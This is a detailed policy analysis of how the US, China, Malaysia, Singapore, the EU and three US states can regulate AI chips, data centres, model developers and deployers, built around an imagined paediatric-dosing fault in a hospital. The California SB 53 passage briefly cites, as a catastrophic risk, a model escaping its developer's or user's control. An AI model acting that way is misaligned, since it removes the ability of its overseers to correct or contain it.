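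The force of a threat to cut off supplies also depends on how easily the company can replace them. Suppose the Singaporean operator makes $30 million a year from a customer that the United States wants it to drop. If it refuses, there is a one in four chance that BIS will cut off its supply of new American chips. With no other chips to buy, it would lose $200 million. The expected loss is $50 million, so an operator that cared only about money would obey. If it could instead buy Chinese chips and limit the damage to $80 million, the expected loss would fall to $20 million and refusing would be profitable, even though American law was the same.

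BIS's threat to refuse further licences is also weaker against a company that already has the chips it needs. The company's H100s will keep working, at least until they need replacement parts. An operator that wants to double its capacity next year has far more to lose than one that plans to run its existing machines until they wear out.

### Who runs the world's data centres

A state may also be able to reach a foreign data centre through the company that runs it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often this is possible by recording the operator's home country for 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, together worth $360 billion.

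The researchers looked for data centre projects in 193 countries and found them in 123. They first asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country, and used Google and industry databases where it found nothing clear. They then checked the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand. A company counted as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Most projects do not publish their computing power, so the researchers used reported investment as a rough substitute.

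| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese, including projects in China | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic (not American or Chinese) | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign | 12% | About 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these include many of the most expensive ones. Among projects with a reported AI use, they run 27 per cent by number and 56 per cent by investment. Richardson and colleagues combined the overall figure of 48 per cent with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48 per cent of the capacity elsewhere, the American government has a possible basis for jurisdiction over about 76 per cent of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

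That figure is much less certain than it looks. It rests on the assumption that American companies run none of the projects whose operator is unknown. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about 75 per cent of the investment, and if the same were true of the rest, the world total would be about 88 per cent. But the researchers found little public information about data centres in China, which seldom have American operators, so the real American share is probably smaller than in the sample. Money is also an imperfect measure of computing power, since land, labour and imported equipment cost more in some countries than in others.

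The data are also old for such a fast-moving industry. Collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, when some of the projects were only planned. In Malaysia, 30 per cent of projects had reported delays, cancellations or similar setbacks, one of the highest rates. The study is good evidence that American companies ran a large part of the expensive infrastructure abroad in 2024, but not that the United States has leverage over exactly three quarters of it today.

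A link of this kind gives a government only a claim to jurisdiction. Richardson and colleagues say that real control depends on the government's power to enforce its orders, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. If the United States ordered an American operator in Malaysia to hand over a customer's records, Malaysia might forbid it to comply. The researchers expect that the United States would have to negotiate many such claims with the host countries.

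The Singaporean company in the hypothetical case belongs to the "other foreign" group, so the United States cannot base jurisdiction on the operator's nationality and has to rely on the chips the company uses. Jurisdiction based on chips may reach further for now, since every AI project in the sample that disclosed its processors used American designs. But Richardson and colleagues expect foreign companies to find substitutes over time, which would make nationality the more important basis.

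Hosting a data centre does not determine who controls it. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) similarly distinguish storing data in a country from controlling the data and the technology that processes them. They treat a country's sovereignty over AI as a matter of degree and express it as a weighted sum, S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N, where D, C and M are its control over data, computing and models, and N is how well AI fits its own languages and values. Each of these four variables runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. Malaysia could raise C by attracting data centres and still have a low total if foreigners supplied the models. The weights are political choices, however, so two governments in identical positions could give themselves quite different scores.

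### Mandalas and graduated sovereignty

Overlapping authority of varying strength has a long history in South-East Asia. The historian O. W. Wolters described the early region as a patchwork of overlapping mandalas (Sanskrit for "circles"). A mandala was a powerful ruler's sphere of influence, which was strong around the court, weaker further out, and had no fixed border. The anthropologist Stanley Tambiah called a similar pattern the "galactic polity", in which lesser centres surrounded a greater one.

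Lesser rulers sent tribute, including miniature trees of gold and silver, and supplied men in wartime. In return they received gifts and protection, and they generally kept control of their internal affairs. They could acknowledge more than one overlord and play the stronger powers off against each other. The Vietnamese emperor Gia Long is supposed to have called Cambodia "an independent country that is slave of two". Overlords and lesser rulers did not always agree on what their relationship was, and an overlord might see tribute where the lesser ruler saw trade or good manners.

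The comparison helps to explain Malaysia's position. Malaysia has its own government and laws, but its data-centre industry needs American chips and may also want Chinese customers. The United States and China can each make demands, but neither has replaced its government. Malaysia also has some room to bargain because both want something from it. The comparison also explains why American influence can be strong in a Taiwanese chip factory and weak in a nearer country that buys little from American companies, since authority under both systems depends more on relationships than on location.

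The mandala is a fair model of how states influence companies abroad, but a poor one of what officials may do at home. A modern state can enforce its law equally throughout its territory. A Malaysian inspector has the same powers in Johor, next to Singapore, as in Kuala Lumpur, and loses them all at the border. Authority in a mandala did not work this way, and European colonisers replaced mandalas with fixed boundaries in the nineteenth century. Mandala ties were also personal. A lesser ruler owed loyalty to a particular overlord and might abandon a weak successor, whereas the foreign direct product rule applies to a chip regardless of who is president or who owns it.

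The anthropologist Aihwa Ong offered a more recent model in a 2000 essay on "graduated sovereignty" in South-East Asia. Ong argued that governments in the region, including Malaysia's, deliberately treated zones and groups of people differently depending on how they fitted into the global economy. A government might give foreign companies in a special zone lighter rules than it applied elsewhere, or discipline migrant workers more strictly than skilled professionals. To attract business, states chose to apply their authority unevenly, and distance from the capital had little to do with it.

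Ong's account fits a government that offers data centres cheap land or quick permits. But it was about how states treat people inside their own borders, and would have to be extended to cover a foreign state that distinguishes between companies there, as the United States now does. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, but exempts chips for companies with American headquarters if the exporter files the required reports. Two otherwise identical Malaysian data centres can therefore face different American rules because one operator has its headquarters in Seattle and the other in Singapore.

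### What each authority can demand

The table applies these hooks to the imaginary case. The entries for China, Malaysia and Singapore describe what international law would generally allow, and each government would still need a domestic law giving it that power.

| Authority | Main hooks | What it can demand, and from whom | Where its power weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Use of American technology | From chip suppliers, a licence for new shipments; from the Singaporean operator, checks on who owns its customers and a licence to keep renting the 2,000 H100s to the developer | It cannot enter the data centre, and its threats matter less if the operator can buy other chips |
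| China | Nationality and territory | From the developer, its data and records, including those it keeps abroad, and obedience to orders about the model | It has no direct hold on the operator, the French company or the hospital |
| Malaysia | Territory | From the operator, access for inspectors, records and compliance with local permits | It can cut the developer off from the servers but can do little to its staff in China |
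| Singapore | Nationality | From the operator, company records and obedience by its managers, including about the Malaysian site | It needs Malaysia's consent to inspect the site |
| European Union | Location, placing on the market and use of output | From the French company and the hospital, compliance with the AI Act; from the developer, the same once its model is on the EU market | It cannot compel staff in China and has no claim under the Act on training before release |

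The American rule, from 2026, is the newest in the table. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it can cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre changes how it uses them. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so the developer's 2,000 are well above it. The same article reports that Malaysia's demands are also growing, as its trade minister has said data centres will have to disclose their AI processor imports and electricity use.

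The United States has no direct authority over the Chinese developer, but it uses the developer's nationality as a reason to impose duties on the Singaporean company, which it can penalize. Similarly, China has no authority over the hospital, but it could order the developer to stop sending updates to the French company.

Suppose doctors in the hospital notice the model recommending wrong doses for children, and European regulators want to know whether the original training data caused the fault. The developer has the answer, and the AI Act gives the regulators a claim to it because the developer's model is on the European market. But if the developer ignores their letters, they cannot search its offices. They can threaten to keep its models out of the Union, which will work if the developer earns a good deal in Europe or hopes to, but probably not if the French company is its only European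 customer.

The regulators have much more power over the French company and the hospital. How much they can require depends partly on what the model does. High-risk systems carry heavier duties, and one example in the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* is AI that assesses whether someone can receive a certain medical treatment. The regulators could order both organisations to stop using the model that afternoon, and both would almost certainly obey. But probably neither could answer the question about the training data.

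## How obligations are graded by compute, risk and company size

Whether the Chinese developer had any duty to document its training data depends mainly on how much compute it used. Lawmakers grade AI companies' duties by the compute used to train a model, how people use it, and the developer's revenue. The European Union relies mostly on compute and use, while California, New York and Illinois combine compute with revenue. The same company may therefore have substantial duties in Europe and none in California.

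### Compute thresholds in the European Union

The AI Act sets duties for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The Act's definition has no compute threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This is only a guide, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP just to transcribe speech falls outside the definition, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP falls inside it.

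The Commission's draft had suggested 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its smaller example models, which universities and non-profit groups had trained for research, were unrepresentative. At least 201 models still exceed the higher figure, and another 126 may, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI cited in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

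The provider of a general-purpose model must write and update technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties.

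The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" (capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models) and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack.

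A provider can dispute the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but it must still meet its obligations while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards don't count at this stage, so a model with dangerous abilities belongs in the higher tier even if its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. The Commission can also put a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in that tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

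The Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 101 of the Act caps these fines at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The imaginary training run

The Commission's guidelines include a formula for estimating training compute from hardware, C = N × L × H × U. N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's top speed in FLOP per second, and U is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice. The guidelines put the top speed of an H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second. If the Chinese developer's chips achieve 40 per cent of that, each does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. A run of 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, then takes

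2,000 × 7,776,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A second formula estimates compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. For a typical large language model, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (essentially the weights) and D is the number of training tokens, which are short pieces of text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost the same as the imaginary run.

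| Length of run on 2,000 H100s | Total FLOP | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 35 hours | 10²³ | Passes the EU's guide for general-purpose models |
| 90 days | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | No further change |
| 145 days | 10²⁵ | Reaches the EU's threshold for systemic risk |
| 180 days | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Above that threshold |
| About 4 years | 10²⁶ | Reaches the threshold in the three American states |

After a 90-day training run, the developer owes only the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models. Its documentation might help the regulators investigating wrong doses for children, but those duties would not have required it to look for dangerous abilities before release. If the run were twice as long, the developer would also owe the systemic-risk duties. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before training and to notify it then if they will cross the threshold, but it would have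 little power over a Chinese company that had not yet supplied anything to Europe.

The 90-day run is below the threshold even allowing for error in the compute estimate. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, and adding 30 per cent gives 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the same error, a developer that stopped after 116 days and reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used more than 10²⁵.

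The total also includes some computation outside the main run. Suppose the developer had spent another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on generating private text to train the model. Its total would be 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The developer would have to count the compute used to generate text it later discarded, but not safety tests or failed experiments. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company modifying a model normally becomes a provider too when the modification uses a third of the original compute. The French company's later fine-tuning would probably use far less.

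### Risk according to use

A model's training compute doesn't depend on whether people use it to write poems or choose drug doses, so the EU also grades AI systems by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The most recent ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

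High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, are legal but carry the heaviest continuing duties. Providers of these systems have to manage risks, check their training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The maximum fine is generally €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems have no special duties.

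The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

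The date for the German hospital therefore depends on what the system does. If it is a medical device that recommends doses, the high-risk rules will probably apply from August 2028. If it decides which patients are eligible for publicly funded treatment, they will probably apply from December 2027. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from these rules until its design changes significantly, so the French company has a reason to launch early and then change the system as little as possible. Systems meant for public authorities, which could include the one in a public hospital, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

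Company size matters less in Europe than in the American laws, but it affects fines. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. The Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger companies for most offences. If the French company had a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules would be €600,000, instead of €15 million under the rule for large companies.

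### Revenue tests in three American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 16 times the imaginary run. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes both laws and New York's amended RAISE Act as sharing one template.

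These laws mainly concern catastrophic risk. California defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A wrong dose given to one patient falls far below these thresholds. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

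Every frontier developer in California must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must report critical safety incidents, and it must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report dangers. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and decides whether to release a model. It must follow that framework, review it every year and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

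The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to publish its report would break the law but would not face a fine under that clause.

Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must be able to see the unredacted documents. The developer then publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. California and New York do not require such an audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2027, Illinois also requires large developers to file a yearly statement of who owns them and whom to contact, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day they fail to file.

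California legislators narrowed the state's bill before it became law to answer opponents, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and excluded models below the compute threshold.

| Tier | Test | Main additional duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
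| EU, banned practice | Use | Must not sell or use the system for it | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU, high-risk system | Use | Risk management, records, human oversight | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, general-purpose model | About 10²³ FLOP, and generality | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice, testing, risk reduction, security | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
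| California, frontier developer | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Report with each new model, protection of whistleblowers | None in the main penalty clause |
| California, large frontier developer | As above, and revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, summaries of internal risks | $1 million per violation |
| Illinois, large frontier developer | Same as California | Also yearly audits and ownership filings | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
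| New York, large frontier developer | Same as California | Safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

A $1 million Californian fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but only 0.002 per cent for one with $50 billion. For the larger company, a fine at the EU's 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion. A very large developer might regard a single Californian fine as a minor expense, though the bad publicity could cost it more.

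### Why legislators chose compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before the model is ready to test, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. Regulators can then prepare for the model's release. Training compute also combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in a single number.

For several years, training compute was a fairly good guide to a model's ability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that researchers could use a model's compute and data to predict how well it would perform. Few companies could afford the largest training runs, so regulators could concentrate on those companies and leave everyone else alone. In 2025 the European Commission estimated that training a model at the 10²⁵ threshold would cost tens of millions of euros.

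Compute thresholds are therefore a practical way of choosing which models to examine. They work less well as a measure of danger.

### How a training total misleads

A fixed compute threshold can become too high for some models and too low for others, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the amount required halves every year. An ability that took a 180-day run on the Chinese developer's chips would take a 90-day run a year later, and the model would no longer reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Models trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP would fall further behind the most advanced ones, but the presumption would still apply to them.

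Distillation widens the gap. A developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a more capable model so that it acquires some of the same abilities. The Commission tells developers not to count the compute that trained the more capable model. A company could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that it never sells, distil it into one that takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and put only the smaller model on the European market. It would have to count the compute used to generate private training text, but that might be a small part of the total.

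A model can also become more capable after training if its user lets it work for longer, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by trying a problem a thousand times and choosing the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that these methods could let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do something that would otherwise require one trained with 10²⁶. Those figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. The benefit varies by task and is probably greatest where a computer can check the answers.

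The extra computation can be so small compared with training that no regulator counting training compute would notice it. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than the imaginary developer's 2,000 chips do in two seconds of training.

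A developer that splits a training run may still have to count all of its compute. The EU counts every stage, including the compute behind any weights that the developer merges or uses as a starting point. California and Illinois also count later fine-tuning. But if a developer trains on 1,000 chips in Malaysia and another 1,000 elsewhere, each data centre accounts for only half the total, and a regulator may have no independent way to add them up. The American rule on remote access avoids part of this difficulty by limiting a data centre's capacity to 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP, the export-control measure of chip power), however long the run lasts.

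Caputo also thought in early 2025 that the returns from larger training runs might be running out. The criticism of thresholds does not depend on that forecast, because if longer reasoning and distillation add to a model's abilities, training compute becomes a worse measure of them even while larger runs still help. Ansari nevertheless considers the thresholds useful for deciding which models need a closer look, which is a fair reading of the evidence so far.

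### Capability tests, total compute and company-level duties

The most direct replacement would be to test what a model can do. A regulator could require stronger safeguards if the model gave useful help with a biological weapon, however little compute its developer had used. But someone would have to test a great many models to find the few that need regulation. Tests also come after the developer has paid for the training, and they can miss abilities that appear only with better instructions or additional software. Developers would have a reason to test half-heartedly. The Commission warned in its guidelines that outside evaluators' methods might be inconsistent at first.

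Another proposal is to count the compute used to run a model as well as to train it. This would cover models that reason for a long time, but a lifetime total would mainly measure popularity. If people generated a trillion tokens a day with the 70-billion-parameter model, it would use 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP daily and match its training compute in about 44 days, without becoming any more capable. A limit on compute per task would be more informative, but regulators would need detailed records of how people use models. This raises privacy problems, and regulators would get no records from people running downloaded weights on their own machines.

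Duties could instead attach to the developer as a whole. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) mentions developer-focused rules as one response to weaker compute thresholds. A company that spends heavily on AI research would have to explain its safety practices for everything it builds, including models it distils or never releases. A company could not easily avoid such rules by changing its training method. But small companies can also build dangerous models. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53 and wrote that further laws might be necessary.

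Revenue is a particularly rough measure of a developer's importance. A new company might raise $10 billion from investors and earn almost nothing in its first year, and a state laboratory might have no revenue at all. Spending on research and computing would identify both more reliably, but it would be harder for outsiders to check than audited revenue.

The American laws apply their strictest duties only to developers that exceed both a compute and a revenue threshold. This spares small companies expensive paperwork, but it also exempts a high-revenue company whose efficient model falls below the compute threshold and a low-revenue company with an enormous model. The EU's approach is better suited to a changing technology, because compute creates only a presumption of systemic risk and the Commission can also designate capable models that used less. This depends on the Commission having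 enough skilled staff to find such models.

### Thresholds and sliding scales

With a sharp threshold, a developer knows in advance which rules apply but also has a reason to stop just short of it. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, one more day on 2,000 chips costs $96,000. But the day that takes the Chinese developer past 10²⁵ FLOP also brings new duties. If complying with them would cost $2 million, the developer might end training on day 144 and accept a slightly worse model, with almost no gain in public safety.

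Under a sliding scale, the duties would grow gradually. For example, a regulator could require 200 × log₁₀(C/10²³) hours of independent testing for any model above 10²³ FLOP. The 90-day run would need about 358 hours and the 180-day run about 419, so doubling the compute would add roughly 60 hours, and there would be no obvious point at which to stop training. A 30 per cent error in the compute estimate would change the requirement by about 23 to 31 hours, depending on its direction. With a sharp threshold, the same error makes no difference to most developers but can determine whether the duties apply to a developer close to the threshold.

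Some duties, such as notifying the Commission or using an independent auditor, cannot be applied by degrees. A sliding scale would also mean that far more companies had to calculate their obligations and could dispute the results. The sensible compromise is to keep a few thresholds for these duties and increase the amount of testing gradually between them.

Thresholds of either sort need regular revision. The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new Act, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. California's approach gives elected politicians more control over who must comply, but an outdated threshold could stay in force for years.

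## How duties are divided among developers, modifiers and deployers

Thresholds help determine how heavy a company's duties are, and other rules determine which company has them. In the imaginary case, the wrong doses for children could come from the Chinese developer's training data, the French company's fine-tuning or how the German hospital enters patients' details. The AI Act gives each organisation different duties. The developer's duties already apply, but those of the French company and the hospital do not yet.

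### What the developer must tell others

Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer must write two sets of documents. One explains how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and the EU's AI Office and national regulators can ask to see it. The other is for companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems, and it must describe the model's abilities and limits well enough for those companies to meet their own legal duties. The French company would receive this set, but the hospital would receive neither because it uses a finished system rather than building one.

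The developer can include in these documents only what it knows. After a 90-day training run, the developer has no duty under the Act to search for dangerous faults. If it never tested the model on children's medicine, it could write accurate documents that do not mention the problem. It can also leave trade secrets out of the documents it writes for the French company. If it publishes the weights under an open-source licence, it usually does not have to write either set of documents.

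The developer keeps these duties even though the French company sells the finished system. According to PPC Land, this does not apply if the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. The French company would then presumably have to take on the model duties, despite knowing much less than the developer about how the model was trained.

### From the French company to the ward

The French company is the provider of the high-risk system, so most of the duties fall to it under Article 16. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended Act, lists these duties. The company must run a quality management system and, before selling the product, put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. It must also correct faults and prove that the system complies if a regulator makes a reasoned request. These duties cover the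 whole system, including any fault that came with the Chinese model.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital must follow the instructions for using the system and assign oversight to competent staff who have the authority to intervene. It must check that the data it controls are suitable, so it would be at fault if its records left out children's weights. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that following the instructions could endanger patients, it must stop using the system and tell the French company and the regulator.

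Some deployers seem unaware of how duties are divided. A practitioner writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, repeatedly met organisations that regarded their own duties as the vendor's job. This is one adviser's experience, but the mistake is easy to make because the provider's list of duties is longer and more technical.

Article 26 requires deployers to tell people about a system that helps make decisions about them only if the use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. That list includes deciding who is eligible for publicly funded treatment. Article 26 doesn't require a hospital to tell a patient about a system that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device, although other laws may still require this.

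### How a hospital can become a provider

A company can move from one role to another without intending to. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they put their own name on it, modify it substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the assessed purpose. Suppose the French company had its system assessed for adults, and the hospital reconfigured it for children. The hospital would probably become the provider and need a new assessment. If the original assessment had already covered children, the same change might have no legal effect. Schnurr points out that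 providers therefore have a strategic choice, because a narrow assessment may be cheaper at first but leaves customers to pay for reassessment when they change something.

The French company would then no longer be the provider of that system, though it would have to help the hospital. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this help includes technical documents, information about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing where relevant. The original provider does not have to help if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

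The rules are less clear for general-purpose assistants. Schnurr imagines a company that gives all its employees a chatbot, which some personnel staff use to compare job applicants. Sorting applications is a high-risk use, but nobody has changed the chatbot or announced a new purpose for it, so it is unclear whether the company has become a provider. A nurse who asked a chatbot about a dose would raise a similar question. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose would turn many ordinary users into providers. Apple and Microsoft, which were among the companies that supported or contributed to the project behind the paper, have an interest in a high threshold, but the concern is still valid. With a very high threshold, however, an organisation could use a chatbot for high-risk work for years and avoid a provider's duties by never writing the purpose down.

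### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify who is responsible for a general-purpose model after someone else fine-tunes it, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, so the European Commission issued guidelines. Under these, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

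Suppose the French company uses 10²⁴ FLOP for fine-tuning, about as much as the developer's 2,000 chips perform in two weeks. The original 90-day run used 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the one-third threshold is about 2.1 × 10²⁴. The French company has used 16 per cent of the original compute, so it does not become the provider of a new model.

The answer can change if the French company neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute. Freshfields explains that the company must then compare its own compute with a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not.

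| What the French company knows about the original model | Threshold (FLOP) | Is 10²⁴ FLOP above it? |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day run, 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 180-day run, 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | Yes, 30 times over |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

The French company therefore counts as a model provider if it doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, but not if it does, even though the fine-tuning is the same. This gives it a reason to ask for the figure, though it might also work it out, since anyone with the weights can count the parameters and would then need only the amount of training data to use the Commission's second formula. Another odd result in the table is that, when the original compute is unknown, a modifier can use a hundred times more compute on a model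 with systemic risk than on an ordinary one before becoming its provider.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, including the data and compute it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick explains that the developer's own later training, however extensive, counts as part of the same model's life.

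Compute is a poor guide to how much a modification matters. A small amount of fine-tuning on bad medical data could make a model dangerous, while a large amount on good translations might do no harm. On a literal reading, three successive companies could each add 30 per cent of the original compute, nearly doubling the total, without any of them becoming a provider. This hardly matters for the French company, because it is responsible for its medical system however little compute it used. The gap matters more when a company alters a model and passes it on without building a high-risk system.

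### The accountability horizon

Even when the law assigns a duty to the right company, that company can lack the information it needs to carry it out. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh call the limit of what an actor can see along the chain the "accountability horizon". A company usually knows the businesses it contracts with but knows little about their suppliers or their customers' customers. Many of the contracts are also private.

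Secrecy is only part of the reason that companies in an AI supply chain may know little about each other's work. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* by Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) notes that a company can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, and that the developer need not know what others will use it for. This is a large part of what makes such models useful, and it means that neither side has to ask the other for this information.

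The German hospital has a contract with the French company and probably none with the developer. It may not know which model is inside the system, what data the developer used, or that another hospital has reported the same wrong dose. Some information also gets lost between companies. If each company passes on 80 per cent of the important facts it has, the hospital learns 64 per cent of those the developer had (0.8 × 0.8). With two more companies in between, it would learn about 41 per cent.

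The hospital's regulator can find out more, because it can demand evidence from the French company and documents from the developer. But those documents describe how the developer trained and tested the model, and may not show what the training data contained about children's doses. The regulator also needs to know that it should ask. If a Spanish company had built a different medical product on the same model, the German regulator might treat a fault in the model as a local problem with one French product.

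Schnurr gives a hospital example in which nobody breaks a rule. One AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second, from another vendor, uses the score to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward after surgery. The first vendor improves its system for elderly patients. Its original assessment had planned for this update, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the second system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. The two vendors may have no contract with each other. Only the hospital deals with both, and it probably lacks the test results that would show the problem.

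### Who should have a duty

One answer is to give the duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose the developer could fix the fault by retraining the model for €3 million. The French company could add a program that checks every dose against the child's weight for €200,000. The 50 hospitals could each pay pharmacists €40,000 a year to check the doses by hand, for a total of €2 million a year. The French company should then have the duty because its solution costs the least.

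The cheapest fix depends on how many companies use the model. If 20 other companies sold medical systems built on it, and each needed its own €200,000 check, the total including the French company's check would be €4.2 million, and retraining by the developer would be cheaper. A regulator looking only at the French company would not see this, and neither would the developer unless its customers told it about the fault.

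Another approach gives the duty to whoever already has the information, so that nobody has to find it out again. This suits duties to disclose. For example, the developer should describe its training data because nobody else can. The approach has a serious weakness as a basis for duties to prevent harm, because a company that is responsible only for faults it knows about has a reason not to look for them. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring tests or by holding companies responsible for what they should have known.

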